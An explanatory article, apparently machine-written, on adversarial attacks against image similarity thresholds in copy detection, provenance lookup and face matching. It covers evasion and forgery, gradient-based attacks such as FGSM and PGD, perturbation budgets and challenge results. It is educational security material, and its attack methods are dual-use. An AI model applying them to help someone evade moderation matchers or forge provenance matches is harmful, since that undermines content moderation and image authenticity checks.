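# Adversarial attacks on image similarity thresholds, and defences against them

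## What an image similarity check decides and how it can go wrong

An image similarity check is an automated test of whether two image files show the same picture or the same person. The software computes a short summary of each image, measures how similar the summaries are, and reports a match if the similarity reaches a fixed threshold. It doesn't compare the files byte by byte because shrinking a photograph, saving it again or sending it through a messaging app changes the file. An adversarial attack deliberately alters the pixels of one image, often too faintly for a person to notice, so that the measured similarity falls on the wrong side of the threshold.

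### One image through a matcher

Suppose a news agency registers a photograph and someone else later uploads a smaller copy of it. The agency's image is the reference and the upload is the query. The system turns the query into a descriptor, which is a list of numbers or bits, and compares it with the stored descriptor of the reference.

Some descriptors, such as the ISCC Image-Code in the international standard ISO 24138, come from a fixed formula. The ISCC software trims any uniform border, reduces the picture to 32 by 32 grey pixels and records its broad patterns of light and dark, by default in 64 bits (Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni, 2026, *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*). Other descriptors come from a trained neural network. The small version of DINOv2, a general-purpose image model from Meta, turns a picture into 384 numbers.

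A perceptual hash is a short descriptor of an image, designed to change little when someone resizes, compresses or lightly edits it. By contrast, changing one bit of the file produces an unrelated cryptographic hash. The Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) calls cryptographic hashing "hard hashing" and perceptual hashing "soft hashing".

Next comes the score. For two strings of bits the usual measure is the Hamming distance, the number of positions at which they differ; two 64-bit codes that differ in 6 places agree in 58. For two lists of ordinary numbers, a and b, it is the cosine similarity:

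cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

Cosine similarity treats each list of numbers as an arrow and takes the cosine of the angle between the two arrows. It equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A closer match has a larger cosine but a smaller distance, so it is simplest to replace distance with a count of the bits that agree. A higher score then always means a closer match.

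The last step compares the score with a threshold. Sun, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Double Down on Defense*, write the whole rule in one line. With f for the descriptor, s for the score, τ for the threshold, r for the reference and q for the query:

M(r, q) = 1 (match) if s(f(r), f(q)) ≥ τ, and 0 (no match) otherwise

With a threshold of 0.70, the matcher M gives the same answer for a pair that scores 0.71 and a pair that scores 0.99, although a very slight change to the images might reverse the answer for the first pair but not the second.

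Face matchers take several extra steps before computing a descriptor. A detector finds the face and estimates five landmarks. The software then rotates and scales the photograph until the landmarks fit a standard template, and crops it. *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold* (Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın, 2026) describes this sequence. These steps are as much a part of the matcher as the network is, because they determine which pixels reach the network.

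### What people use matchers for

The oldest large use of image similarity checks is finding copies. When a moderator removes a picture, a platform wants to catch later uploads without another human review. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) lists several kinds of images that platforms look for: known images of child sexual abuse, which services across the industry find with Microsoft's PhotoDNA; copies of the live-streamed Christchurch shooting; images that fact-checkers have already examined; and unauthorised copies of copyrighted work.

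A newer use is recovering an image's provenance. C2PA, an industry standard, lets a camera or editing program attach a signed record of a file's origin and edits, called a manifest. Taking a screenshot or uploading the image to a platform can remove the manifest. A service that has kept the image's descriptor can then look the image up in a registry and recover the manifest. C2PA calls an identifier used this way a soft binding, which can be either a descriptor or an invisible watermark.

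In face verification, the system compares a new photograph with one already on file for the person and accepts or rejects the claimed identity.

Finally, people want to know whether a picture is unaltered. A cryptographic hash can confirm this, but only for an exact copy of the file. Recompressing the image makes the test fail, and people may then be tempted to use a similarity match instead.

### Setting the threshold

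Developers set the threshold empirically. They collect pairs of images that should match and pairs that should not, compute the similarity scores, and compare the two distributions. In practice the distributions overlap, and a threshold in the overlap misses some related pairs and accepts some unrelated ones. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but misses more related pairs. A better descriptor separates the distributions more, but the trade-off remains for any given descriptor.

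The common procedure is to choose a false-match rate, the share of unrelated pairs that the matcher wrongly accepts, and tolerate the missed matches that result. For a rate of 1%, the threshold is the score that 99% of unrelated pairs stay below. Parlayıcı and colleagues calibrate their face thresholds this way on 500 photographs, which form 124,750 pairs. They point out that the sample size is still 500, because pairs that share images are not independent.

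Kazempourradi and colleagues at Original Pictures Technologies measured how many more matches are missed when the threshold is stricter. They built a registry of 98,985 product photographs and applied 35 ordinary edits to copies of registered images, including compression, cropping and pasting onto another picture. With the threshold set for one false match in 10 million unrelated pairs, the small version of DINOv2 found 61.2% of the edited copies. At one in 100 million, it found 57.1%. SSCD, a network trained specifically for copy detection, fell from 71.2% to 69.7%. Two 64-bit codes could not meet the stricter limit, because doing so would have required a Hamming distance below zero.

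### False matches in a large registry

A false-match rate of 1% is sometimes tolerable when comparing one face with one photograph on file, but a registry lookup compares the query with every entry. If the registry holds N images and the average false-match rate per pair is p, the expected number of false matches for an unregistered query is N × p.

At a false match rate of 1 in 10 million comparisons, an unregistered query image produces an expected 0.1 false matches against a registry of 1 million images and 10 against a registry of 100 million, with the same descriptor and threshold. At the 1% rate, it would produce an expected 10,000 false matches against the smaller registry.

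The expected number of false matches differs from the chance of getting at least one. As Kazempourradi and colleagues note, that chance is at most N × p (or 1, if N × p is larger), where N is the number of images in the registry and p is the false match rate per pair. The bound holds even when the comparisons depend on one another. False matches tend to cluster, since a plain white mug resembles many other plain white mugs, so some queries may return dozens and most none. To keep the chance below 1% in a registry of ten million images by this bound, an operator would need a false match rate below one in a billion. Their benchmark could not measure a rate that low, so an operator of that size has to extrapolate or collect far more unrelated pairs.

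As a system of this kind grows, false alarms increase much faster than missed copies, because most queries have no true match. In 2021, according to Douze and colleagues, Facebook searched billions of images a day against a database of hundreds of millions. They conclude that operators can act only on high-confidence matches, which means setting a high threshold and missing many copies. A true copy that someone has already cropped or captioned may only just clear the threshold, so an attacker who starts from that copy has less work to do.

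The accuracy of a calibrated false-match rate depends on the unrelated pairs used to set the threshold. In the video part of their benchmark, Kazempourradi and colleagues set thresholds so that 1% of unregistered queries would find a match, but on fresh clips between 3.2% and 6.8% did, depending on the method. The 500 calibration queries were versions of only 20 clips. The threshold also depends on which pairs count as unrelated. Product catalogues reuse artwork, such as the same design on cases for different phones. When the researchers left these near-copies in and labelled them as different products, the share of edited copies that DINOv2's small version found at the 1% setting fell from 62.5% to 19.4%, because the threshold had to rise to exclude the near-copies. Thresholds are therefore unreliable on data unlike those used to set them, yet face-privacy studies have copied theirs from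 paper to paper.

### Evasion, forgery and the altered original

Evasion means changing an image that should match so that it no longer does. In the notation above, M(r, q) = 1 before the change and M(r, q′) = 0 after it, where q′ is the altered query. This helps people who want to repost a removed picture or sell copies of a photographer's work. In provenance, evasion prevents the check from linking a picture to its record, which lets people use the picture without restrictions or cast doubt on its origin.

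Some people evade image matching to protect their privacy. Face-recognition systems index photographs that people post of themselves, without asking permission, and tools such as Fawkes and LowKey let people perturb their pictures before posting so that the systems fail to link them. Face-recognition researchers call evasion "dodging", and in work on these privacy tools they report a successful attack as successful protection. The mathematics is the same as in a malicious attack, but whether a high success rate is desirable depends on whose photograph it is and who is searching.

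In forgery, by contrast, the attacker changes an image so that it matches one it should not match. The aim may be to claim somebody else's credentials, for example by making a fabricated picture retrieve the provenance record of a real news photograph. Young and colleagues add that an attacker may want to make an authentic picture look synthetic or to overwhelm a validation service. They also describe an attack through the registry, in which someone prepares an image before it enters the database so that its hash collides with that of a chosen innocent picture. A moderation system would then flag the innocent picture. In face recognition, forgery is called impersonation, and the attacker gains a match with another person's identity.

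Forgery is harder in a lookup than in a single comparison. Kazempourradi and colleagues counted an attempt as successful only if the chosen target became the top match in the registry and passed the threshold.

The remaining failure can be caused by ordinary editing. If somebody changes a few details of a genuine photograph, such as a number on a sign or a face in a crowd, the matcher still finds the original. That is correct for a search result, but it becomes an error when a person or a program takes the match as evidence that the picture is unaltered. The error benefits anyone who wants to pass off a doctored image as genuine. Kazempourradi and colleagues write that a fingerprint (their word for a descriptor) which can still retrieve the original after someone has edited the picture is "by design, not a tamper detector". In Young and colleagues' scheme for checking provenance, the service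 therefore follows a lookup by comparing a cryptographic hash of the submitted file with the one in the recovered record. If the two differ, the result reads "media modified". Even if they agree, a result that rests on a similarity match alone gets the lowest confidence grade and goes to a human reviewer.

No threshold fixes all of these problems. With a higher threshold, a forger must raise the similarity score further and the matcher rejects more of the doctored originals, but an evader doesn't have to lower the score as far. A lower threshold does the reverse. The choice of threshold also affects experimental results. Parlayıcı and colleagues observe that setting it too low makes dodging look harder than it is and impersonation look easier. An attack success rate, the share of attacked images for which the matcher returns the result the attacker wanted, therefore means little without the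 false-match rate at which the researchers measured it.

### What the attacker knows

The US standards institute NIST (2025) sorts attacks on machine learning by how much the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, a strong assumption made to test the worst case. Sun and colleagues assume that their white-box attacker knows the defence too, but not the random numbers it draws afresh for each comparison. A black-box attacker doesn't know the model's internal parameters and works with whatever the system exposes in normal use. A gray-box attacker falls in between, and might know a network's architecture but not its parameters.

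A black-box attack depends heavily on what the system returns for each query. If it returns the score, the attacker can make a small change and see whether it helped and by how much. If it returns only the decision, most small changes have no visible effect until one crosses the threshold. Even so, anybody with an account can use those decisions as feedback. Douze and colleagues describe a user who uploads a picture, sees the platform block it, edits it slightly and tries again. Young and colleagues recommend that providers of detectors for AI-generated images hide confidence scores, limit the number of queries and admit only known partners. The same reasoning also applies to image matchers.

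A transfer attack avoids querying the target. The attacker computes the perturbation on models they have access to and hopes it also works on the target. Kazempourradi and colleagues used an ensemble of three public descriptors for this. The face-privacy studies that Parlayıcı and colleagues examine usually optimise the perturbation on three recognition networks and test it on a fourth.

Attackers evade a check far more often when they know how it works. Across eight learned perceptual hashes without any added defence, Sun and colleagues report an average evasion rate of 98.6% for white-box attacks and 20.6% for black-box ones. White-box attacks are a practical threat because several of the best descriptors are free to download. A service that runs one of them unmodified exposes most of what a white-box attacker needs, perhaps everything except the threshold.

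### How large a change is

An attacker with no limits could replace the whole picture, so researchers set a perturbation budget, which is the largest pixel change the attacker may make. There are two common ways to state this budget.

One limit is a maximum change to each pixel value. Each colour channel of an ordinary image takes whole-number values from 0 to 255, called grey levels here. A budget of 8 means that no value may change by more than 8, which mathematicians write as a bound on the L∞ norm. Kazempourradi and colleagues use budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 grey levels, and 16 is common in the face literature.

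The other measure is total length, or the L2 norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. It limits the overall amount of change, but the attacker can spread that change thinly or concentrate it in one place. Converting between the two measures requires the size of the image. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, changing every value by a single grey level gives an L2 norm of about 1.5, while changing only two values from 0 to 1 gives about 1.4.

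Defenders use the same measure of perturbation size. A certified radius is the size below which a perturbation provably cannot change the matcher's decision, and Sun and colleagues state their radius as an L2 length.

Neither measure captures visibility very well, so many papers also report a quality figure such as PSNR, which compares the image with the size of the error in decibels. A higher PSNR means the altered image is closer to the original. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, evasion at 2 grey levels gave a PSNR of 47.3 dB, a change they describe as imperceptible, while forgery at 16 grey levels gave 28.9 dB.

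An attack's success rate rises steeply with its budget. Parlayıcı and colleagues ran one standard transfer attack on the same 300 face photographs at several budgets, scoring the whole image as most earlier papers do. It succeeded 3.2% of the time with a budget of 8 grey levels, 59.6% with 16 and 96.3% with 32. A success rate reported for only one budget can therefore make the attack look much weaker or stronger than it is at others.

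Studies also differ in what they count as a successful attack. Sun and colleagues count an evasion only if the matcher accepted the image before the attack. Parlayıcı and colleagues count a dodge as successful when the detector finds no face at all, because a system cannot match a face it cannot find. Kazempourradi and colleagues judge every attack on an ordinary 8-bit image, because rounding to 8 bits can spoil the perturbation.

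### Why surviving compression proves little about attacks

Developers of perceptual hashes test them against changes such as compression, resizing, blur and colour shifts, often with excellent results. In the benchmark by Kazempourradi and colleagues, every image method still found the original almost perfectly after compression, rescaling and changes of brightness or colour. But white-box attacks that changed each pixel value by at most 2 grey levels defeated every learned descriptor they tested, on every image. Heavy JPEG compression routinely changes pixel values by more than that, so the size of the changes cannot explain why the attacks succeeded.

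Compression changes an image without regard to the matcher. The file format determines the direction of the errors, and most of them barely change the score. An attacker searches for the direction in which the score falls fastest and uses the entire budget there. A matcher passes a compression test if M(r, T(q)) = 1 for each transformation T on a list, but it is secure against an attacker only if M(r, q + δ) = 1 for every perturbation δ within the budget. Even a long list of transformations leaves nearly all of those perturbations untested.

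A check can also be good at recognising edited copies but easy to forge, or the reverse. After a centred crop that kept 70% of each side, SSCD ranked the right original first for 98% of images and the ISCC code for only 12%. But the ISCC code resisted forgery far better. At 8 grey levels, Kazempourradi and colleagues made 97% of unrelated images match a chosen target under SSCD, while even at 16 grey levels they managed only 4% with the ISCC code.

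A guarantee against small perturbations covers only the perturbations it is defined for. Sun and colleagues state that their certified radius does not extend to arbitrary crops, rotations or colour changes, which they test separately by experiment. Any of these changes can exceed the radius many times over, even when no one intends an attack.

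## Theory: why a small change can move the score across the threshold

With the reference fixed, the similarity score depends only on the pixel values of the query. Write S(x) for the score of an image x against the reference r, so that S(x) = s(f(r), f(x)). The attacker wants a list of pixel changes, δ, that is as small as possible and still carries S to the other side of the threshold τ. For evasion, the problem is

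minimise ‖δ‖ subject to S(q + δ) < τ

and for forgery the condition becomes S(q + δ) ≥ τ. In either case the altered pixel values must stay within the range that the file format allows.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, measure a classifier's robustness at a given image by the size of this smallest change. Geometrically, it is the distance from the image to the decision boundary, where the classifier's answer switches. Most of the theory concerns programs that name the object in a picture, but the same geometry applies to a matcher, which is a classifier with two possible answers and a boundary at S = τ.

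Experimenters often fix a budget ε instead and push the score as far as they can within it. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) describes an attack as maximising the model's loss, a number that grows as its answer gets worse, over an allowed set of perturbations. Against a matcher, an evader minimises S and a forger maximises it.

### The first-order estimate

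Finding the exact minimum is hard, because the score of a neural network is a complicated function of a great many pixel values. Over a short enough distance, however, a smooth function is nearly a straight line, which gives the first-order estimate:

S(q + δ) ≈ S(q) + g · δ

Here g is the gradient of the score at q. It has one entry per pixel value, the rate at which the score rises as that value rises. The product g · δ is the sum of the pixel changes, each multiplied by its entry in g. A white-box attacker can compute the gradient efficiently by backpropagation, the procedure also used to train networks.

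The largest change in the score depends on how the budget limits δ. Under an L2 budget of ε, the maximum is ε‖g‖₂, where ‖g‖₂ is the L2 length of the gradient. The attacker reaches it by pointing δ along the gradient or directly against it. Under a per-pixel budget of ε, the maximum is ε‖g‖₁, where ‖g‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The attacker reaches it by changing every pixel value by the full ε, up or down depending on the sign of its gradient entry.

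Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based their explanation on this sum. If an image has n pixel values and the average entry has size m, the aligned changes add up to εmn. The effect on the output therefore grows with n, even though the limit on the change to each pixel value stays the same. Their simplest demonstration used logistic regression rather than a deep network. For this model, the fast one-step attack described below is the exact worst case. The model's error rate in separating handwritten 3s from 7s rose from 1.6% to 99% after a change of 0.25 per pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. That is a large change for a photograph, but these digits are almost pure black and white, and people could still read them.

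A neural network's vulnerability grows more slowly with image size than the formula εmn might suggest, because the gradient's entries shrink as the image gets larger. *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) proves that, for many standard architectures before training, ‖g‖₁ grows as the square root of the number of inputs, so it doubles when an image has four times as many pixels. The paper also reports that the average size of the gradient closely tracks measured vulnerability, which is good evidence that the first-order estimate accounts for much of that vulnerability.

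### How far away the threshold is

Rearranging the estimate gives a distance to the threshold:

smallest L2 change ≈ |S(q) − τ| / ‖g‖₂

If a query scores 0.90 and the threshold is 0.75, the attacker must lower the score by 0.15. If the gradient has length 0.5 when pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of length 1 in the best direction would lower the score by 0.5, so the attacker needs a change of length about 0.15 / 0.5 = 0.3.

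If a change with an L2 length of 0.3 is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224 by 224 colour image, each value changes by 0.3 / √150,528, or about 0.0008. On a scale of 0 to 255, that is about 0.2 grey levels, which an ordinary 8-bit file can't store. But if all values have equal influence, changing one value in five by a whole level lowers the score by the same 0.15. The L2 length then rises to about 0.68, which is still less than a quarter of the length of a change of 2 grey levels everywhere. The numbers in this example are invented, but real distances are evidently small too, since Kazempourradi and colleagues needed no more than 2 grey levels to defeat every learned descriptor they attacked.

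For a linear score, the L2 formula is exact, and the smallest change is the perpendicular step from the image to the boundary. *DeepFool* (2015) bases an attack on this step. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) explains that because a network's boundary is curved, the method repeats the step, computing a new gradient at each new point. If the limit is on the change to each pixel, ‖g‖₁ replaces ‖g‖₂ in the denominator. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) uses the same denominator to construct an adversarial example for a linear classifier.

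### Why random noise does so little

Suppose that in the example all 150,528 values have equal influence on the score. Each gradient entry then has a size of about 0.0013. If every value changes by one grey level at random, up or down, most of the effects cancel and the score typically moves by about 0.002. If every value instead changes by one grey level in whichever direction lowers the score, the first-order estimate is a fall of 0.76. That estimate is unreliable for so large a fall, but the score would clearly cross the threshold well before the changes reached a full grey level.

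If all 150,528 values influence the score equally, aligned changes move it about 388 times as far as changes with random signs. This is because the effects of n aligned changes add up in proportion to n, whereas the sum of n random signs has a typical size of √n, which makes the ratio √n. Equal influence gives the largest ratio. The ratio is about 310 if the gradient's entries follow a bell curve, and much smaller if a few pixels dominate the score.

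Fawzi and colleagues proved a general version of this result. For a linear classifier with d inputs, noise in a random direction must be roughly √d times as long as the smallest adversarial change to alter the answer. The same holds for a curved boundary if the curvature is small enough. An attacker who can use any combination of m randomly selected independent directions needs a perturbation about √(d/m) times as long as the smallest adversarial change. With access to 1% of the directions, that is about ten times as long.

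They checked this prediction on four combinations of network and image collection, using 1,000 images for each. Even when m was a hundredth of d, the average measured distance was within 10% of the predicted one. These networks were object classifiers, and the agreement may not be as close for matchers. The result still undermines any defence that relies on attackers having only a rough idea of the gradient, because in high dimensions a rough idea may be enough.

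Training on random noise also does little to protect a network against adversarial attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a network on digits with random changes added to every pixel, and it still misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% for the same kind of network trained without noise. Training on adversarial examples reduced the error rate to 17.9%.

Plain noise can still work when a pair is already close to the threshold. With the gradient from the example, random changes of 8 grey levels move the score by about 0.016. A pair at 0.90 is more than nine times that distance above the threshold of 0.75, so it is practically safe. A pair at 0.76 drops below the threshold about one time in four, so a user who keeps uploading the picture with fresh noise would need about four attempts on average and no knowledge of the matcher. Very strong noise can also work whatever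 the signs of the individual changes, because a grainy picture may have a different descriptor from a clean one.

### Following the gradient in one step or many

The first-order estimate leads directly to the fast gradient sign method, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. For evasion it computes

q′ = q − ε · sign(g)

where sign(g) replaces each gradient entry with +1, −1 or 0. A forger adds the term instead of subtracting it. The method needs one gradient and takes one step. Against GoogLeNet, an image classifier, a change equal to the smallest step of an 8-bit image was enough to alter the label of a photograph. For an L2 budget, there is a variant that divides the gradient by its length instead of taking signs, as the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) describes.

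A single long step relies on the slope at the starting image, and the slope changes along the way. Projected gradient descent therefore takes many short steps of size α and computes a new gradient after each:

q₍ₜ₊₁₎ = Π(q₍ₜ₎ − α · sign(∇S(q₍ₜ₎)))

Here ∇S(q₍ₜ₎) is the gradient at the current image. If a pixel value has moved more than ε from the original, the projection Π returns it to that limit. A forger again reverses the sign of the step.

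Projected gradient descent could get stuck at a poor local solution and miss stronger attacks. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running it from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images. The runs ended at widely separated perturbations, but with very similar loss values. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, but acknowledged that their search might have missed rare, far more damaging perturbations. If projected gradient descent fails against a matcher, that is therefore evidence, but not proof, that the matcher resists attack.

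The same methods work on similarity scores. Mahmoudifar (2026), in *Security Evaluation of CNN-based Authentication System under Adversarial Attack*, applied both to a face matcher that compares cosine similarity with a fixed threshold, and the many-step method degraded its performance more. Ghildyal and Liu (2023), in *Attacking Perceptual Similarity Metrics*, used them on measures designed to imitate human judgements of similarity. They chose pairs of distorted images for which every human judge had agreed on which looked more like the original, then perturbed the preferred image until the measure ranked the other one closer. Every measure they studied was vulnerable.

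Researchers disagree about how far the straight-line picture explains these successes. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are "too linear", but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) disputes this. Many networks divide their input space into many regions, and the output is exactly linear within each. In its strict form, the linear explanation implies that an image and its one-step adversarial version lie in the same region. The paper found that they lie in different regions, and that the adversarial direction crosses more regions than a random direction does. It concludes that the linear explanation is false.

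That does rule out the strict form. But a path made of many short straight pieces can still be nearly straight overall, so the number of pieces doesn't measure how much it bends. Fawzi and colleagues plotted sections of real decision boundaries and found very little curvature except where the boundaries of several classes met. For a matcher, this suggests that the first-order estimate gives the right direction and a rough size, but an accurate answer takes many steps.

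### The exact copy

The distance estimate fails for an exact copy. When the query equals the reference, their cosine similarity is 1, the highest value possible. The gradient of a smooth function is zero at such a maximum, so the formula divides by zero. Taken literally, the result would mean that no perturbation could separate the two images.

As an attacker changes an exact copy of the reference image, the similarity score falls slowly at first and then faster. If both descriptors are scaled to length 1 and the query's is a distance c from the reference's, their cosine similarity is exactly 1 − c²/2. Lowering it to 0.75 therefore requires a distance of about 0.71. If a well-chosen pixel change moves the descriptor twice as far as its own L2 length, the attacker needs an L2 change of about 0.35. An exact copy can therefore be nearly as easy to push below the threshold as an edited one, even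 though the score's gradient is zero at the exact copy.

An attack that starts exactly at the copy has no gradient to follow, but any small displacement produces one. The random starting points that Mądry and colleagues used would provide that displacement. *Person Re-identification Method Based on Color Attack and Joint Defence* (2021) describes an attack that also avoids the zero gradient, because it measures distance from a noisy copy of the image instead of the image itself. A very large safety margin calculated from the gradient at an exact copy is therefore not a useful measurement.

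### A toy binary hash

Many perceptual hashes end in a string of bits, and for these the score moves in jumps. A typical design computes several numbers from the image and compares each with a cut-off, writing 1 if the number is above it and 0 if it is below. Here is an invented 8-bit hash with every cut-off at zero:

| Bit | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number computed from the image | +9.0 | −0.4 | +6.2 | +0.3 | −7.5 | +0.8 | −5.1 | −3.6 |
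| Hash of the image | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hash that a forger wants | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Suppose the matcher accepts a pair when at least 6 bits agree. An exact copy of the image agrees with the original in all 8 bits, so an attacker has to flip 3. The easiest are bits 4, 2 and 6, whose numbers lie within 0.8 of the cut-off. If compression moves every number by 0.2, no bit flips and the hash looks stable. If an attacker moves the numbers by slightly more than 0.8, each towards its cut-off, the pair no longer matches.

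The forger starts with 4 bits in agreement and needs 2 more, which must come from bits 2, 3, 5 and 7. Bit 2 is easy to flip. The next easiest is bit 7, whose number must move by more than 5.1. Forgery is harder than evasion in this example because the forger must choose from those four bits, while an evader can flip whichever bits are easiest to flip.

The toy example leaves out the fact that changing a pixel usually moves several of the numbers at once. It also treats all the numbers as equally easy to move. In a real hash, the first bits to flip are those whose numbers are close to the cut-off relative to how strongly they respond to changes in the pixels.

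Small pixel changes usually leave every bit unchanged, so the gradient of the final bit count is zero almost everywhere. This gives little protection against an attacker who knows the formula, because the numbers behind the bits usually vary smoothly and the attacker can follow their gradients instead. The jumps in the bit count are a real obstacle for a black-box attacker who receives only that count.

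### Smooth scores and the choice of threshold

An image matcher needs a score that changes gradually, so that a recompressed photograph still matches the original. An attacker can use these gradual changes to find out which small edits move the score towards the threshold. This doesn't work against a cryptographic hash, but such a hash also can't match a recompressed photograph.

Smoothness alone does not make a score vulnerable. If the score can never change by more than L per unit of L2 length, then no perturbation shorter than |S(q) − τ| / L can cross the threshold, so a smaller L gives a larger safe distance. Certified radii rest on guarantees of this kind. Ideally, the score would change slowly in every direction, but a matcher must also ignore some very large pixel changes. *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* (Sharif, Bauer and Reiter, 2018)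 reports L2 changes of at least 15.83, out of a possible 55.43, for two small colour photographs after a slight shift and rotation. This is equivalent to changing every value by about 73 grey levels.

On a 224 by 224 image, the same average change would have an L2 length of about 111. In the worked example, a perturbation of length 0.3 crossed the threshold. A matcher that finds shifted copies therefore has to keep its score high under some changes hundreds of times longer than the ones that defeat it. Two unrelated photographs may be no further apart in pixel distance than a picture and its shifted copy, so the score can't depend on pixel distance alone. It has to change very little in some directions and sharply in others, and attackers look for the directions in which it changes sharply.

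Raising the threshold makes forgery harder and evasion easier. In the worked example, raising it from 0.75 to 0.80 cuts the evader's estimated distance by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2. For a forger who starts from an unrelated image with a score of 0.10 and the same gradient length, the estimated distance grows by only 8%, from 1.3 to about 1.4. Requiring 7 agreeing bits for a match in the toy hash has a similar effect. The evader then needs a shift of just over 0.4 instead of 0.8, and the forger needs one of 6.2 instead of 5.1.

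Forgery is not always harder. The distance depends on the slope as well as the gap in score, and the slope may be steeper around an unrelated image. Mahmoudifar set the threshold where the rates of false acceptance and false rejection were about equal and found that attacks on pairs of different people succeeded more often than attacks on pairs of the same person. The largest budget was 0.010 on a scale from −1 to 1, or about 1.3 grey levels.

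### Whether pixel norms measure visibility

All these distances are measured in pixel space, and researchers usually take a short distance as a sign that people won't notice the change. The shifted photographs show that a picture can also change by a huge L2 distance and look almost the same. Sharif and colleagues tested whether a small distance guarantees that two images look alike. They recruited 399 people to label small images. Different people saw the originals, adversarial versions made to look unchanged, and versions at a similar pixel distance made to mislead people as well.

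With handwritten digits, participants labelled 95% of the originals correctly and 97% of the ordinary adversarial versions. A member of the team edited the digits by hand, changing 4.5% of the pixels on average, and participants labelled only 3% of these correctly. For small colour photographs at an L2 distance of 6, accuracy was 93% on originals, 89% on versions made to look similar and 57% on versions made to look different. When each value could change by at most 0.1, the figures were 91%, 79% and 36%. Sharif and colleagues conclude that a small norm is neither necessary nor sufficient for two images to look alike.

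This is convincing for the large budgets used in the study. A change of 0.1 per value is about 25 grey levels, and an L2 length of 6 spread evenly over a 32 by 32 colour image is about 28 per value. The paper acknowledges that lower limits might make it impossible to mislead people. Its participants also named what they saw, which is a different task from spotting an altered picture. The study is therefore weaker evidence that a small norm fails to keep an image recognisable at the budgets of 2 to 8 grey levels common in attacks on matchers.

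In *Examining the Human Perceptibility of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition*, Spetter-Goldstein, Ruiz and Bargal (2021) ran four black-box attacks on face matching and paid people to judge whether photographs had been digitally altered, after showing them an obvious example. Detection generally rose with the size of the perturbation, but unevenly. For one attack, people judged correctly 71% of the time at an average L2 size of 8.5, 60% at 10.0 and 95% at 11.6. They conclude that L2 length is a poor measure of perceptibility because its relation to human detection isn't linear.

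That conclusion sets too strict a standard, since a curved relation would do no harm if larger perturbations were always easier to see. The dip from 71% to 60% would be a better objection, but it could be chance because only 100 images were judged per attack. Alterations also seemed easier to notice in bright photographs with a lot of visible skin, so a perturbation of the same pixel length can be visible on a smooth cheek and invisible in hair or foliage. Spetter-Goldstein and colleagues also found that DSSIM, a common measure of structural difference between images, rose almost in step with L2 length, so reporting both adds little.

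Other budgets are based on perception. The CIEDE2000 formula measures the difference between two colours. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) reports that values below 1 are generally considered imperceptible and values between 2 and 10 noticeable at a glance. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* (2020) sets the limit with LPIPS, a distance that compares a neural network's internal responses to two images and draws on human judgements of similarity.

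However, LPIPS is itself a learned similarity score, and small changes to an image can distort it too. *E-LPIPS* (2019) kept images within a small L2 distance of the originals but raised one version of LPIPS to about three times the average distance between different pictures in the collection. In *R-LPIPS* (2023), almost imperceptible changes of at most 0.05 per pixel value pushed nearly all test images beyond an LPIPS of 0.5, a level at which people should see a difference. Pixel norms are crude, but they are fixed formulas that an attacker can't manipulate in this way, and they let readers compare experiments. Showing that people won't notice an attack requires a test with human viewers.

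## Laboratory attacks on copy detection and provenance lookup

Facebook's 2021 Image Similarity Challenge was an early large test of copy detectors against deliberately perturbed images. Teams received 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 were edited copies of pictures in a reference set of one million. The best entries did so well in the development phase that the organisers, Douze and colleagues, made the final round harder and added adversarial images.

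The organisers had no access to the teams' models or their outputs. They guessed which networks the teams might be using, attacked those networks with full knowledge of them, and hoped that the perturbations would transfer. Their attack balanced the size of the pixel change against the change in the descriptor. It also applied a different random edit to the image at every step, so that the perturbation would still work after later edits.

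To measure the damage, they attacked queries for three descriptors and scored the results with micro average precision. This measure pools the proposed matches for all queries and ranks them by score. It is higher when correct matches rank above wrong ones, and reaches 1 for a perfect system.

| Network attacked | PSNR of the attacked image | Multigrain | HOW | SSCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.563 | 0.500 | 0.812 |
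| ResNet-50 | 30 dB | 0.120 | 0.270 | 0.779 |
| ResNet-50 | 40 dB | 0.329 | 0.431 | 0.802 |
| SSCD | 40 dB | 0.447 | 0.466 | 0.719 |

A PSNR of 40 dB corresponds to a typical error of about 2.6 grey levels per pixel value, and 30 dB to about 8. The attack on ResNet-50 ruined Multigrain, which uses a ResNet-50 network. SSCD's score fell very little under attacks on other networks, and by less than 0.1 under the attack on SSCD itself. Douze and colleagues thought that a term in SSCD's training probably made it less sensitive.

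*Results and findings of the 2021 Image Similarity Challenge* (2022) also calls the adversarial images "relatively harmless" to the competition entries, compared with the other edits. It suggests that the attacks did not target the exact models in use, or that combining several models protected the teams. However, a few entries were very sensitive to perturbations computed on Dino, the predecessor of DINOv2.

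These results were less reassuring than they looked, because many scores could have dropped below a strict threshold while the ranking changed little. An attacked copy lowers the average precision mainly when wrong matches outrank it, and every query in the three-descriptor test had a true match in the reference set.

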